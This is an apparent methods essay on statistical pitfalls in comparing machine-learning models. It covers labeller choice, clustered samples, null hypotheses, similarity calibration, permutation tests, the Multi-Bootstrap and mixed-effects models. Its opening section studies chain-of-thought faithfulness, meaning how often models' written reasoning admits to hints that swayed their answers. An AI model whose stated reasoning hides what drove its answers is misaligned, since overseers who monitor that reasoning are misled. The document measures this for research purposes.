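Someone, or some program, has to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, labelled the same 10,276 influenced answers in three ways. A search for 38 telltale text patterns gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4 percent. Passing the texts without a match to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every text independently, gave 69.7 percent. The choice of labeller also changed the ranking of the 12 models, as these four show:

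| Model | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% (5th) | 84.9% (2nd) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order between these two labellers. The rank correlation is 0.67, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the relative rankings as stable, which these figures contradict. Qwen3.5-27B leads OLMo-3.1-32B by 27 points with one labeller and trails it by 13 with the other. With about 1,000 or more influenced answers per model, both differences would be highly significant, so more data would not settle which model is more faithful.

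Much of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. A text might note that the professor suggested B, work through the chemistry, and arrive at B. The pattern search counts any mention as faithful, but Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, and it labelled texts like this unfaithful. For professor hints, the search and panel counted 883 answers as faithful that Sonnet did not, while Sonnet counted only two that they did not. Text length may also have contributed, because the panel was given only the first 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens (words and word fragments), while OLMo-3.1-32B's median reasoning ran to 3,290 tokens.

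Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if they labelled independently. For professor hints, pₒ is 0.565 and pₑ is 0.537, so kappa is only 0.06. For hints about the grading system, it is 0.42.

Young had no human labels to show which labeller was closer to the truth. Zaman and Srivastava checked their labeller, the language model gpt-oss-20b, against 100 hand-labelled texts, and it labelled 80 correctly. Their error rates imply that 16 of the texts acknowledged the hint. The labeller found five of these and wrongly added nine others. Labelling every text "not acknowledged" would have been correct for 84. A GPT-4o labeller got 87 right but found only four of the 16.

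Errors like these shrink the measured differences between models. The first labeller caught 31 percent of real acknowledgements and wrongly reported an acknowledgement in 11 percent of the other texts. At those error rates, two models with true faithfulness rates of 20 and 60 percent would score about 15 and 23 percent.

Strategies are harder to label than answers. Arcuschin and colleagues found a kappa of 0.994 between a person and a language model on which answer a text supported. Agreement with human labels was only about 0.21 on whether a model had switched arguments between two questions. In an example from *ReasoningFlow* (2026), two annotators disagreed on whether a sentence proposing the midpoint formula was reasoning or planning. *BiasTrace* (2026) dropped two labels whose kappa stayed below 0.3.

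Labels may also be less reliable for one model than for the other. If annotators miss a strategy more often in one model's texts, the models can appear to differ even when they use it equally often.

High agreement on small units can hide disagreement on larger ones. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, two language models checked mathematical solutions for illogical shortcuts and agreed on 98.3 percent of steps. If their disagreements were independent from step to step, they would disagree about at least one step in 43 percent of 33-step solutions.

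### Five answers to one question are not five questions

Suppose a researcher has 200 influenced answers from each of two models. Model A's reasoning acknowledges the hint in 120 of them (60 percent) and model B's in 96 (48 percent). All the numbers in this example are invented. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the 12-point difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.48 × 0.52/200) = 4.9 points,

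and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 21.7 points. The researcher would conclude that A is more faithful.

But suppose the 200 answers came from 40 questions sampled five times each. Some questions make it easy to mention the hint, so five answers to one question tend to be alike. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction for this, the design effect:

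DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With n = 5 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The variance triples, and the 200 answers carry as much information as 67 independent ones.

| Assumed correlation within a question | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent answers) | 2.3 to 21.7 points |
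| 0.5 | −4.8 to 28.8 points |
| 1 (five identical answers) | −9.7 to 33.7 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, the data no longer show which model is more faithful. Sampling each question 50 times instead of five would narrow the interval by only about 8 percent. Asking 200 different questions once each would require no more samples than the original design and would restore the first interval.

In a real study, the researcher would estimate the correlation from the data or average the five answers to each question and treat the 40 averages as the observations. Miller recommends averaging, and found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. With fewer than about 50 questions, standard errors that allow for clustering tend to be too small, so even the wider interval may be too narrow.

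If both models answered the same questions, the researcher can instead analyse the difference between them on each question, which removes the variation they share. If the models' averages on each question had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about 0.1–23.9 points. In a hint test, though, this works only for questions on which the hint influenced both models, which may be few.

### What a difference in the text supports

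A difference that holds up across labellers, hints and samples shows that two models write differently, but they may still compute their answers in similar ways. For example, both could depend equally on a professor's suggestion even though only one had learned to mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that written reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false.

To show that the models compute differently, researchers have to intervene, for instance by editing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. To attribute the difference to a training method, they also need several training runs with each method.

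Adding the hint in a hint test is already an intervention. In Young's data, Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer in 44.6 percent of hinted runs and MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2 percent, although their accuracy without hints was similar (84.6 and 86.8 percent). Some of these switches may have happened by chance, which repeated runs without a hint would reveal. The switch rates are still more direct evidence than the written reasoning that the two models use hints differently, and measuring them doesn't require labeling any text.

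## Choosing the null hypothesis

Researchers who compare neural networks commonly use one of three null hypotheses, and each answers a different question.

| Null hypothesis | How to simulate it | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairing | Match model A's result for each input with model B's result for a different input | The two models respond to inputs in related ways |
| Random weights | Repeat the analysis on untrained networks with the same architecture | Training contributed to the pattern |
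| Retraining | Repeat the analysis on new runs of the same recipe | The difference exceeds the seed-to-seed spread |

A claim that two recipes produce models that reason differently needs the retraining null. Rejecting either of the others leaves that claim untested.

Suppose a researcher trains one model with recipe A and another with recipe B, then calculates attributions for both on the same 1,000 photographs. The two models' attributions have an average rank correlation of 0.55. The researcher then matches each of model A's attribution maps with model B's map of a different photograph, and in 500 such shuffles the average correlation never exceeds 0.10. The researcher also compares model A with 100 untrained networks, and the correlation never exceeds 0.15. These results don't establish that the recipes lead to different reasoning, even though both are highly significant and 0.55 is well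 short of a perfect match.

But two runs of recipe A might also have an average correlation of 0.55 with each other, and so might two runs of recipe B. In that case, changing the recipe made no more difference than changing the seed. The significant results showed only that the two models have something in common and that it came from training.

Testing each model separately against random networks does not show that the two models differ. If a probe must be more than 70 percent accurate to pass this test, and it scores 71 percent on model A and 69 percent on model B, only model A passes. But a gap of two percentage points may be ordinary between two training runs of the same recipe.

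A claim about two fixed models doesn't require retraining.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis at the time tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights are random.

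The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the analysis averaged the activations over each sentence and found the main directions in which these averages varied. It then correlated each sentence's position along each direction with whether the review was positive. Although the model was untrained, some correlations had p-values below 0.05, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

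A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random network keeps words such as "wonderful" and "awful" distinct, and a probe can use that difference.

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher chooses a statistic, such as probe accuracy, calculates it for the trained network, and repeats the whole analysis on B networks with fresh random weights. The p-value is

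p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network does at least as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With B = 100, the result is still significant when up to four random networks do at least as well.

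Using a small number of random networks, B, does not cause extra false positives, but it makes the test coarse. A researcher who tests 12 layers and divides the significance threshold by 12 needs at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at predicting the sentiment of 1,000 sentences, but none was significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have made it significant. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the vectors that represent individual words, and random layers preserve it.

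The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations on their names. The random networks kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers, the trained model's advantage was about 25 standard deviations, which is large mainly because the random networks differed so little from one another. It is therefore a poor measure of how much the trained layers added.

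What the test can show depends on which weights researchers randomise. Randomising all of them tests whether training contributed anything, while randomising all but the word vectors tests whether the layers above them did. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained copy of the network, so they should specify what they randomised when they report that a result "beat random networks".

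### Why bigger models look more alike

Researchers use shuffled pairings mostly to judge how similar two networks' activations are. Interest in this question grew after Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks improve, they converge on a shared way of representing the world, even if one processes images and the other text. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks are unrelated.

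One reason is width. Suppose two models process the same n inputs, and that each input produces dₓ activations in one model and d_y in the other. Many similarity measures start from the covariance between every activation in one model and every activation in the other, which makes dₓ·d_y covariances. If the models are unrelated, the true covariances are all zero, but the estimates are not. For independent activations with a variance of one, each squared estimate averages 1/(n − 1), so together they average

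dₓ·d_y/(n − 1).

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), one of the most popular measures, divides this total by a quantity that is based on the covariances within each model and grows more slowly with width. For two unrelated models of equal width d, the score is roughly d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In real networks, many activations are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller. Gröger and colleagues also prove that width inflates the score when there is some real similarity. With a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the models get wider, however weak the true similarity is.

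Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem. For each input, the researcher finds the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each model, then calculates the share of these neighbours that the models have in common. For unrelated models and n inputs, the average overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the models' widths. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Depth inflates the scores as well. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That score tends to be too high for the same reason as the best of many probe scores, but here the number of comparisons is the product of the two depths. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, while a 32-layer and a 40-layer model have 1,280. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard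 deviations above the average for the smaller pair of models and 3.3 for the larger pair. Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real gap is smaller.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together. They shuffle the inputs for one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, then compare every pair of layers again and record the highest score. After repeating this a few hundred times, they add the observed score to the list and take roughly the 95th percentile as a threshold, τ. If s is the observed score, the calibrated score is

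(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. The shuffled scores come from models of the same width and from the same search over layers, so the threshold rises with both.

Calibration can reverse which pair of models looks more similar. Suppose two large models have a raw similarity of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while two small ones have a raw similarity of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10. After calibration, the large models score 0.20 and the small ones 0.33. The shuffling has to cover the whole search for the most similar pair of layers, because when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair separately and then took the highest score, deeper models still scored higher.

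### Do models converge on one representation?

Gröger and colleagues used this method to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | Correlation with ability, calibrated scores |
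|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first three measures compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, and they lost much or all of their trend. Unbiased CKA already corrects for the effect of width, but it still showed a clear trend before calibration, perhaps because that correction does not cover the search over layers. The trend in neighbour overlap barely changed. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but that there is little evidence they converge on the same overall arrangement.

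A remaining correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is not negligible. But the 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, so they provide much less evidence about the effect of ability than 204 independent pairs would.

The shuffled-pairing null was rejected for all 204 pairs, both for neighbour overlap and for the CKA measures that largely lost their trend. Most pairs had a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. These tests show that a language model and a vision model represent a text and its image in related ways, but not whether better models are more alike, because the null was rejected for even the weakest pairs.

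*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., September 2026) challenged the conclusion about neighbourhoods on the grounds that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could therefore explain the contrast between their results.

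To separate the two, You and colleagues designed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they link all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then calculate the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this overlap also generally rose with the models' ability. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

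You et al. then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the models disagreed about its length. As they tightened this requirement in three steps, neighbour overlap fell to 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 percent of its original value, and tree overlap fell to 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 percent. The trend with ability also flattened, which is more informative than the drop in scores, because a stricter requirement is bound to lower them. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

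Their tree may be less global than it sounds, because a shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so more than half of its links are between nearest neighbours. That could explain part of the close agreement between the two measures. The evidence that exact distances converge less is stronger, because it appeared with both measures.

### When a null is too easy to reject

Shuffling works only if the inputs would be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If a data set contains ten sentences from each of 100 articles, sentences from the same article will resemble each other, and shuffling all 1,000 freely breaks up these groups as well as the pairing. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles, for example by moving whole groups together.

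Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) encountered an extreme version of the problem in *PHYSSAE*. They studied small networks trained to solve physics equations, such as those for heat flow and shock waves. Each network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution at that point. They wanted to know whether the networks' activations represented physical quantities, such as how steep the solution is.

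The first test considered shuffles a quantity's values among the points. Every smooth quantity passed, scoring more than five standard deviations above the shuffled average. Neighbouring points on a smooth surface have similar values, and shuffling turns that surface into noise. A network's activations are usually smooth too, so they will match almost any smooth surface better than noise, whatever the network has learned.

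Patil and colleagues therefore switched to a harder null. For each of six equations, they compared the trained networks with 20 others: five untrained and 15 trained on the other equations. A quantity passed if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the 20. Of 25 quantities, 13 passed when the score came from the best-matching sparse feature and 16 when it came from a probe. This threshold is slightly lenient because a score can pass even if one of the 20 networks scores higher, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.095. At that rate, two or three of the 25 quantities would pass by chance, far fewer than the number that did.

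The clearest successes involved sharp features. For one equation that produces a shock wave, a probe explained 85 percent of the variance in steepness, against a threshold of 42.5 percent. For the heat equation, probes were almost perfect on every network, including the untrained ones, so a trained network could hardly do better. The trained heat network had solved its equation to within 0.1 percent, and its failure to beat the null showed only that the quantities were too easy to represent.

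A network can also beat the null without having learned its task. The networks for one equation, which describes a wave moving at high speed, failed to solve it, with an average error of 98 percent. They still beat the null on all four quantities with sparse features and on three of the four with probes. Training had changed these networks in a way that was specific to their equation.

Patil and colleagues also tested their null on a quantity that should not beat it. Before training networks on three new equations, they predicted that certain terms of each equation would beat the null by a set margin and that the size of the solution, which any network can represent, would not. All five predictions held. Including a quantity like this is a simple way to check whether a null is too easy to beat, because if this quantity beats the null, the other positive results mean little.

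### From random networks to retrained ones

A comparison between one trained network and one random network is hard to interpret by itself. A correlation of 0.2 between their attribution maps may be unusually low, or it may be normal for any two networks with that architecture. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, October 2026), a study of weather and ocean models, addressed this by also comparing random networks with each other.

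Lucatelli and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain a weather model's forecasts for Hurricane Laura, which struck the United States in 2020. They then explained the same forecasts after replacing the model's weights with random ones, using five different seeds. The trained model's attributions always correlated less with the random models' attributions than the random models' attributions did with each other. The trained model's maps therefore differed from what the architecture produces by default. The same pattern held for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for 50 on which the model had made its largest errors.

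The extra predictions make the result more general for this model, but the number of networks stays the same. If the trained model were interchangeable with the five random ones, it would still be the odd one out by chance up to one time in six. Ruling that out would require more random seeds.

The same design can test a claim about recipes if retrained networks replace the random ones. The researcher trains several runs of recipe A and several of recipe B, then measures the explanation distance between every pair of runs. If the recipes lead to different reasoning, the distances between A runs and B runs should be larger than those between runs of the same recipe. Shuffling the recipe labels among the runs gives a p-value for this difference.

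Untrained networks with random weights cannot replace the retrained ones here, because two models trained on the same task are usually more similar to each other than to an untrained network, whether or not their training recipes differ.

Studies that compare scores instead of explanations show how much the retraining null can matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the spread between retrained models as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". Its earlier comparisons had assumed this spread was zero, but the measured variance from training was about twice the variance from sampling test questions, the only kind most error bars include.

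A result can be significant against one null but not the other. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model on training sets of four sizes. With the original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples improved the error score by 0.010, with a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.020. The interval excludes zero but accounts only for the choice of test items. With three new seeds, the average scores for the four sizes all fell between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one test item in 1,000.

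Training runs that are equally accurate on familiar data can still differ widely on other data. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of a speech recognition model that differ only in their seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings from the collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. In a separate check, the spread between training runs was 8.9 times as wide as the interval calculated by resampling the test recordings.

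## Testing the difference between two models

A researcher can test the retraining null, that two recipes' explanations differ no more than the seed-to-seed spread, in five steps:

1. Fix the explanation method, its settings and the explanation distance before seeing any results.
2. Train several runs of each recipe, each with its own seed.
3. Explain all the runs on the same inputs, and calculate one distance for each pair of runs by pooling over the inputs.
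4. Calculate T, the average distance between runs of different recipes minus the average distance between runs of the same recipe.
5. Reassign the recipe labels among the runs in every possible way and recalculate T each time. The p-value is the share of labellings that give a T at least as large as the real one.

The first step keeps the researcher from trying several distances and reporting only the most striking one. The choice of distance can determine the result, since two models with similar raw scores can have different top features.

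### Permuting the run labels

Suppose recipes A and B produce credit models, and the researcher wants to know whether A's models rely on income more or less than B's. For each run, the researcher averages the size of income's attribution over the same 1,000 applicants. With three runs per recipe, the invented results are 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 for A, and 0.21, 0.25 and 0.29 for B. The recipes' averages differ by 0.05.

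The distance between two runs is the gap between their averages. The nine distances between an A run and a B run average 0.057, and the six distances within recipes average 0.053, so T is only 0.003. There are 20 ways to label three of the six runs "A", but swapping the A and B labels leaves T unchanged, so there are ten different splits. The real split has the second-largest T of the ten, which gives a p-value of 0.20.

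Because every split counts twice, the smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of labellings:

| Runs per recipe | Labellings | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

Three runs per recipe can never give a significant result at the usual threshold, however different the explanations are. A single run per recipe can't show whether the recipes differ, because there are no distances between runs of the same recipe to subtract.

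When there are too many labellings to list, researchers sample them at random and count the real labelling as part of the sample. With 5,000 random labellings, the smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, or about 0.0002, as *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) explains. Sampling does not help with three runs per recipe, because the 5,000 draws would repeat the same 20 labellings.

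A t-test on the distances would wrongly treat them as independent. Five runs per recipe give 45 distances, but each run appears in nine of them, so one unusual run shifts all nine. Permuting the labels of whole runs, rather than shuffling the 45 distances, accounts for this dependence.

A small p-value means that the two recipes' runs do not come from the same distribution. The recipes may differ on average, or one may be more sensitive to the seed. Reporting the average distance within each recipe separately helps distinguish these cases. Another possible test statistic is the distance between the two groups' average explanations. *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (2026) does this with maps of where AI agents went in a virtual escape room, redistributing whole runs between the groups 3,000 times.

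### Which labels can be swapped

Run labels, like shuffled inputs, must be interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If all the A runs used an older version of the training data and all the B runs used a newer one, a significant result could come from the difference in training data.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between one interpretability metric and transfer scores across 21 language models. Shuffling the scores freely among the models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within families of related models gave 0.405. The correlation might only reflect differences between families.

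Runs sometimes come in natural pairs, as when a researcher fine-tunes each of several pretrained models with both recipes, so that the two resulting models share a starting point. The test should keep these pairs together and randomly flip the sign of each pair's difference. This removes variation that the pair shares, but it leaves fewer arrangements. Five pairs allow 32 sign patterns and a smallest two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so reaching the 0.05 level takes at least six pairs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses this test on training seeds, adds that the paired differences must be symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis, which equal averages do not guarantee. Giving two architectures the same seed does not make them a useful pair, because the seed will usually affect each one in unrelated ways.

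### The variance formula

For a signed quantity such as income's average attribution, a t-test can use the size of the difference as well as the ordering of the runs. It needs a standard error that includes the variation between runs. Let the attribution for input i in run s of recipe r be

y = μᵣ + uᵢ + bᵣₛ + eᵣₛᵢ.

Here μᵣ is the average for recipe r, uᵢ is how far input i tends to be above or below average in every model, bᵣₛ is how far run s is from its recipe's average, and eᵣₛᵢ is the run's remaining deviation on input i. Let σ_run and σ_item be the standard deviations of b and e.

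Now average over S runs and N inputs. The run deviations contribute a variance of σ_run²/S, because there are S of them. The item-by-run deviations contribute σ_item²/(S·N), because there are S·N of them. The input terms uᵢ are the same for both recipes and cancel in the difference. The two recipes' errors are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of the difference = 2(σ_run²/S + σ_item²/(S·N)).

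In the credit example, suppose σ_run is 0.04, σ_item is 0.2, N is 1,000, and the observed difference stays at 0.05 regardless of the number of runs.

| Analysis | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error | Needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, ignoring variation between runs | 0.009 | z = 5.6 | 1.96 |
| One run each, with σ_run known from elsewhere | 0.057 | z = 0.87 | 1.96 |
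| Five runs each | 0.026 | t = 1.95 | 2.31 |
| Ten runs each | 0.018 | t = 2.76 | 2.10 |

The first two rows describe the same data, but a researcher gets overwhelming evidence of a difference by ignoring variation between runs and almost none by including it. The required t-values are higher than 1.96 because the researcher has to estimate this variation, and an estimate from only a few runs is rough. If the true difference is 0.05, five runs per recipe will detect it about 40 percent of the time, and ten runs, the number Kamp and colleagues used for each of their language models, will detect it about 74 percent of the time.

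More inputs hardly help. With five runs per recipe, going from 1,000 inputs to a million raises t only from 1.95 to 1.98. Ten runs per recipe on 100 inputs each would give a significant t of 2.5 and require a fifth as many explanations as five runs on 1,000 inputs.

Variation between runs can dominate the result even when it looks negligible in the raw data. Here it makes up 4 percent of the combined variance of b and e. Averaging over 1,000 inputs divides the other 96 percent by 1,000 but does not reduce the variance between runs, which then makes up 98 percent of the variance of the average.

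The formula assumes that the difference between the recipes is the same for every input. If the difference varies across inputs with a standard deviation of ν, a claim about new inputs requires adding ν²/N to the variance, and more runs do not reduce this term. It is usually small with 1,000 inputs. With 60 inputs and a ν of 0.2, it would be about 1.5 times all the other variance in the ten-run design combined.

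### Measuring the seed noise

The standard deviation between runs has to be estimated from repeated training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. For weeks, the researchers compared versions using one run each. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a range of 7.7 points. They withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

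Their conclusion that training noise was about twice the noise from sampling 1,000 test questions seems to come from comparing this 7.7-point range with a margin of error of ±3.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95 percent margin, the standard deviations are 4.4 points for training and 1.7 for sampling, a ratio of about 2.5.

Three runs are enough to show that seed noise is a problem, but not to measure it well. The 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. This interval is also based on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, but two good runs and one bad one could mean that training occasionally fails. The researchers caution that they are assuming the same noise estimate applies to their other model families.

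They also calculate how many runs per recipe would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference Δ:

S ≈ 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)².

With a σ of 4.4 points, detecting their largest effect (6.3 points) would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they had the resources to run. For the credit example, the formula gives 14 runs.

The same three seeds hardly affected the models' written reasoning, which was always in Greek, with typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. Seed noise in accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of seed noise in explanations, so researchers have to measure the spread of the quantity they intend to compare.

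One accuracy difference did hold up across many runs. Six models trained only on examples with written reasoning averaged 73.6 percent, and nine that had a second training phase with other examples averaged 66.7 percent. A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008, which means that about four of the 5,005 ways to choose six runs out of 15 produced a difference at least as large. But the runs also used different versions of the training data. Permuting labels only within each version left 16 possible labellings, so the p-value could not fall below 0.0625. The real labelling gave the second-largest difference, for a p-value of 0.125. The difference is probably real, but the design can't rule out an effect of the data versions.

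### The Multi-Bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for comparisons with several runs and a limited set of test inputs. It draws runs at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original study. It does the same with the inputs, then recalculates the difference between the models using the runs and inputs drawn. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results approximates the uncertainty from both the runs and the inputs. If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, the method averages over them first.

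The method draws the same seeds for both recipes when runs are paired, and draws seeds separately for each recipe when they are not. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign, so it is one-sided.

Sellam and colleagues tested the method on gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly a model's tendency to link each of 60 occupations with male or female pronouns correlated with US employment statistics. A correlation of zero would mean no bias of this kind. Across 25 BERT models that differed only in their seed, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a study of one model could have reported either a weak bias or a strong one.

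They then trained each of the 25 models further on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, with a paired p-value of 0.001. Next, they trained 25 new models on such text from the start to see whether this reduced bias further. The new models could not be matched one-to-one with the earlier ones, so the comparison was unpaired.

| What the bootstrap resampled | Further reduction | p |
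|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.064 | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds gives strong evidence about these 60 occupations, but the evidence about occupations in general is weak. Running the two partial analyses separately would not have shown this, because each leaves out a source of error that the other includes.

The Multi-Bootstrap works best with many runs, because the proof that it is valid assumes many runs and many inputs. With five runs, resampling makes the standard error about 11 percent too small on average. In the credit example, that would raise the test statistic from 1.95 to 2.18, above the usual threshold of 1.96, even though the t-test finds no significant difference. Sellam and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 from only five pairs of runs. A sign-flip test on five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.03, even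 when it is one-sided, so the smaller p-value depends on the large-sample approximation holding with very few runs.

The method suits quantities that are averages over inputs, such as the attribution to income or the share of attribution on a photograph's background. It works poorly for distances between runs, because drawing with replacement often selects the same run twice, and a run's distance from itself is zero. These zeros make the recipes look more consistent than they are. Permuting the labels avoids this problem.

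### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates all the sources of variation at once. It treats the difference between recipes as a fixed effect, a quantity to estimate, and the runs and inputs as random effects, samples from larger populations. Psychologists use this approach when both their participants (the equivalent of runs here) and their test items are samples, as *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains.

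*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends these models for comparing machine-learning systems. The test fits two versions to the same data, one with a difference between the systems and one without, and compares how probable each version makes the data. If ℓ₀ is the likelihood without the difference and ℓ₁ the likelihood with it, a ratio ℓ₀/ℓ₁ close to zero is evidence that the systems differ.

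Their test has a random effect for each sentence but none for each run. Copying it would be a serious mistake in a comparison of recipes, because it treats 1,000 attributions from one run as independent once the inputs are accounted for. In the credit example with five runs per recipe, it would give a z of about 12 instead of a t of 1.95. The remedy is to add a random effect for the run:

attribution = overall average + recipe difference + input effect + run effect + residual.

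When every recipe has the same number of runs and every run uses the same inputs, this model gives essentially the same result as a t-test on run averages, and the t-test is easier to check. Mixed models are more useful when some explanations are missing, when there are both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, or when the researcher wants to know whether the difference depends on a property of the input. Hagmann and colleagues, for example, test whether one system's advantage grows as texts become easier to read. With only a few runs, the usual approximation for the likelihood ratio produces false positives too often, so researchers should use a version that corrects for the small number of runs.

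They also have to decide whether to let the recipe difference vary from input to input. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* describes the dispute over such terms in psycholinguistics, where some researchers include as many as possible and others include only those that improve the fit. Extra terms tend to reduce false positives but can hide real effects. The run effect should stay in the model either way, because the claim is about the population of runs.

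Hagmann and colleagues applied their method to a fine-tuning technique for summarising news articles. The best version scored 44.72 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, against 44.15 for the best version of an older system (p < 0.0001). But when they included all 30 combinations of settings and seeds that the technique's developers had suggested, its average score fell to 41.06, and the older system was significantly better.

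Most of that drop came from one setting, which accounted for 15 percent of the variance in individual scores. The seed accounted for only 0.7 percent, which Hagmann and colleagues call negligible. That is still a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between seeds, nearly twice the 0.57-point gain of the best version. In a similar machine translation example from slides by Riezler and Hagmann, differences that were significant with three seeds disappeared when the comparison included 768 trained versions of each fine-tuned system, covering many learning rates and dropout settings.

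If the claim is about a recipe that fixes every setting, only the seed should vary between runs. If the claim is about a technique that other people will tune for themselves, the runs should cover the settings they might reasonably choose.

### Comparing whole explanations

Two recipes can have the same average attributions and still differ. Suppose half of recipe A's runs rely on a tumour cell's radius and half on its perimeter, while every run of recipe B uses the two equally. Both recipes give the features the same average importance, so a t-test on either feature will not detect the difference.

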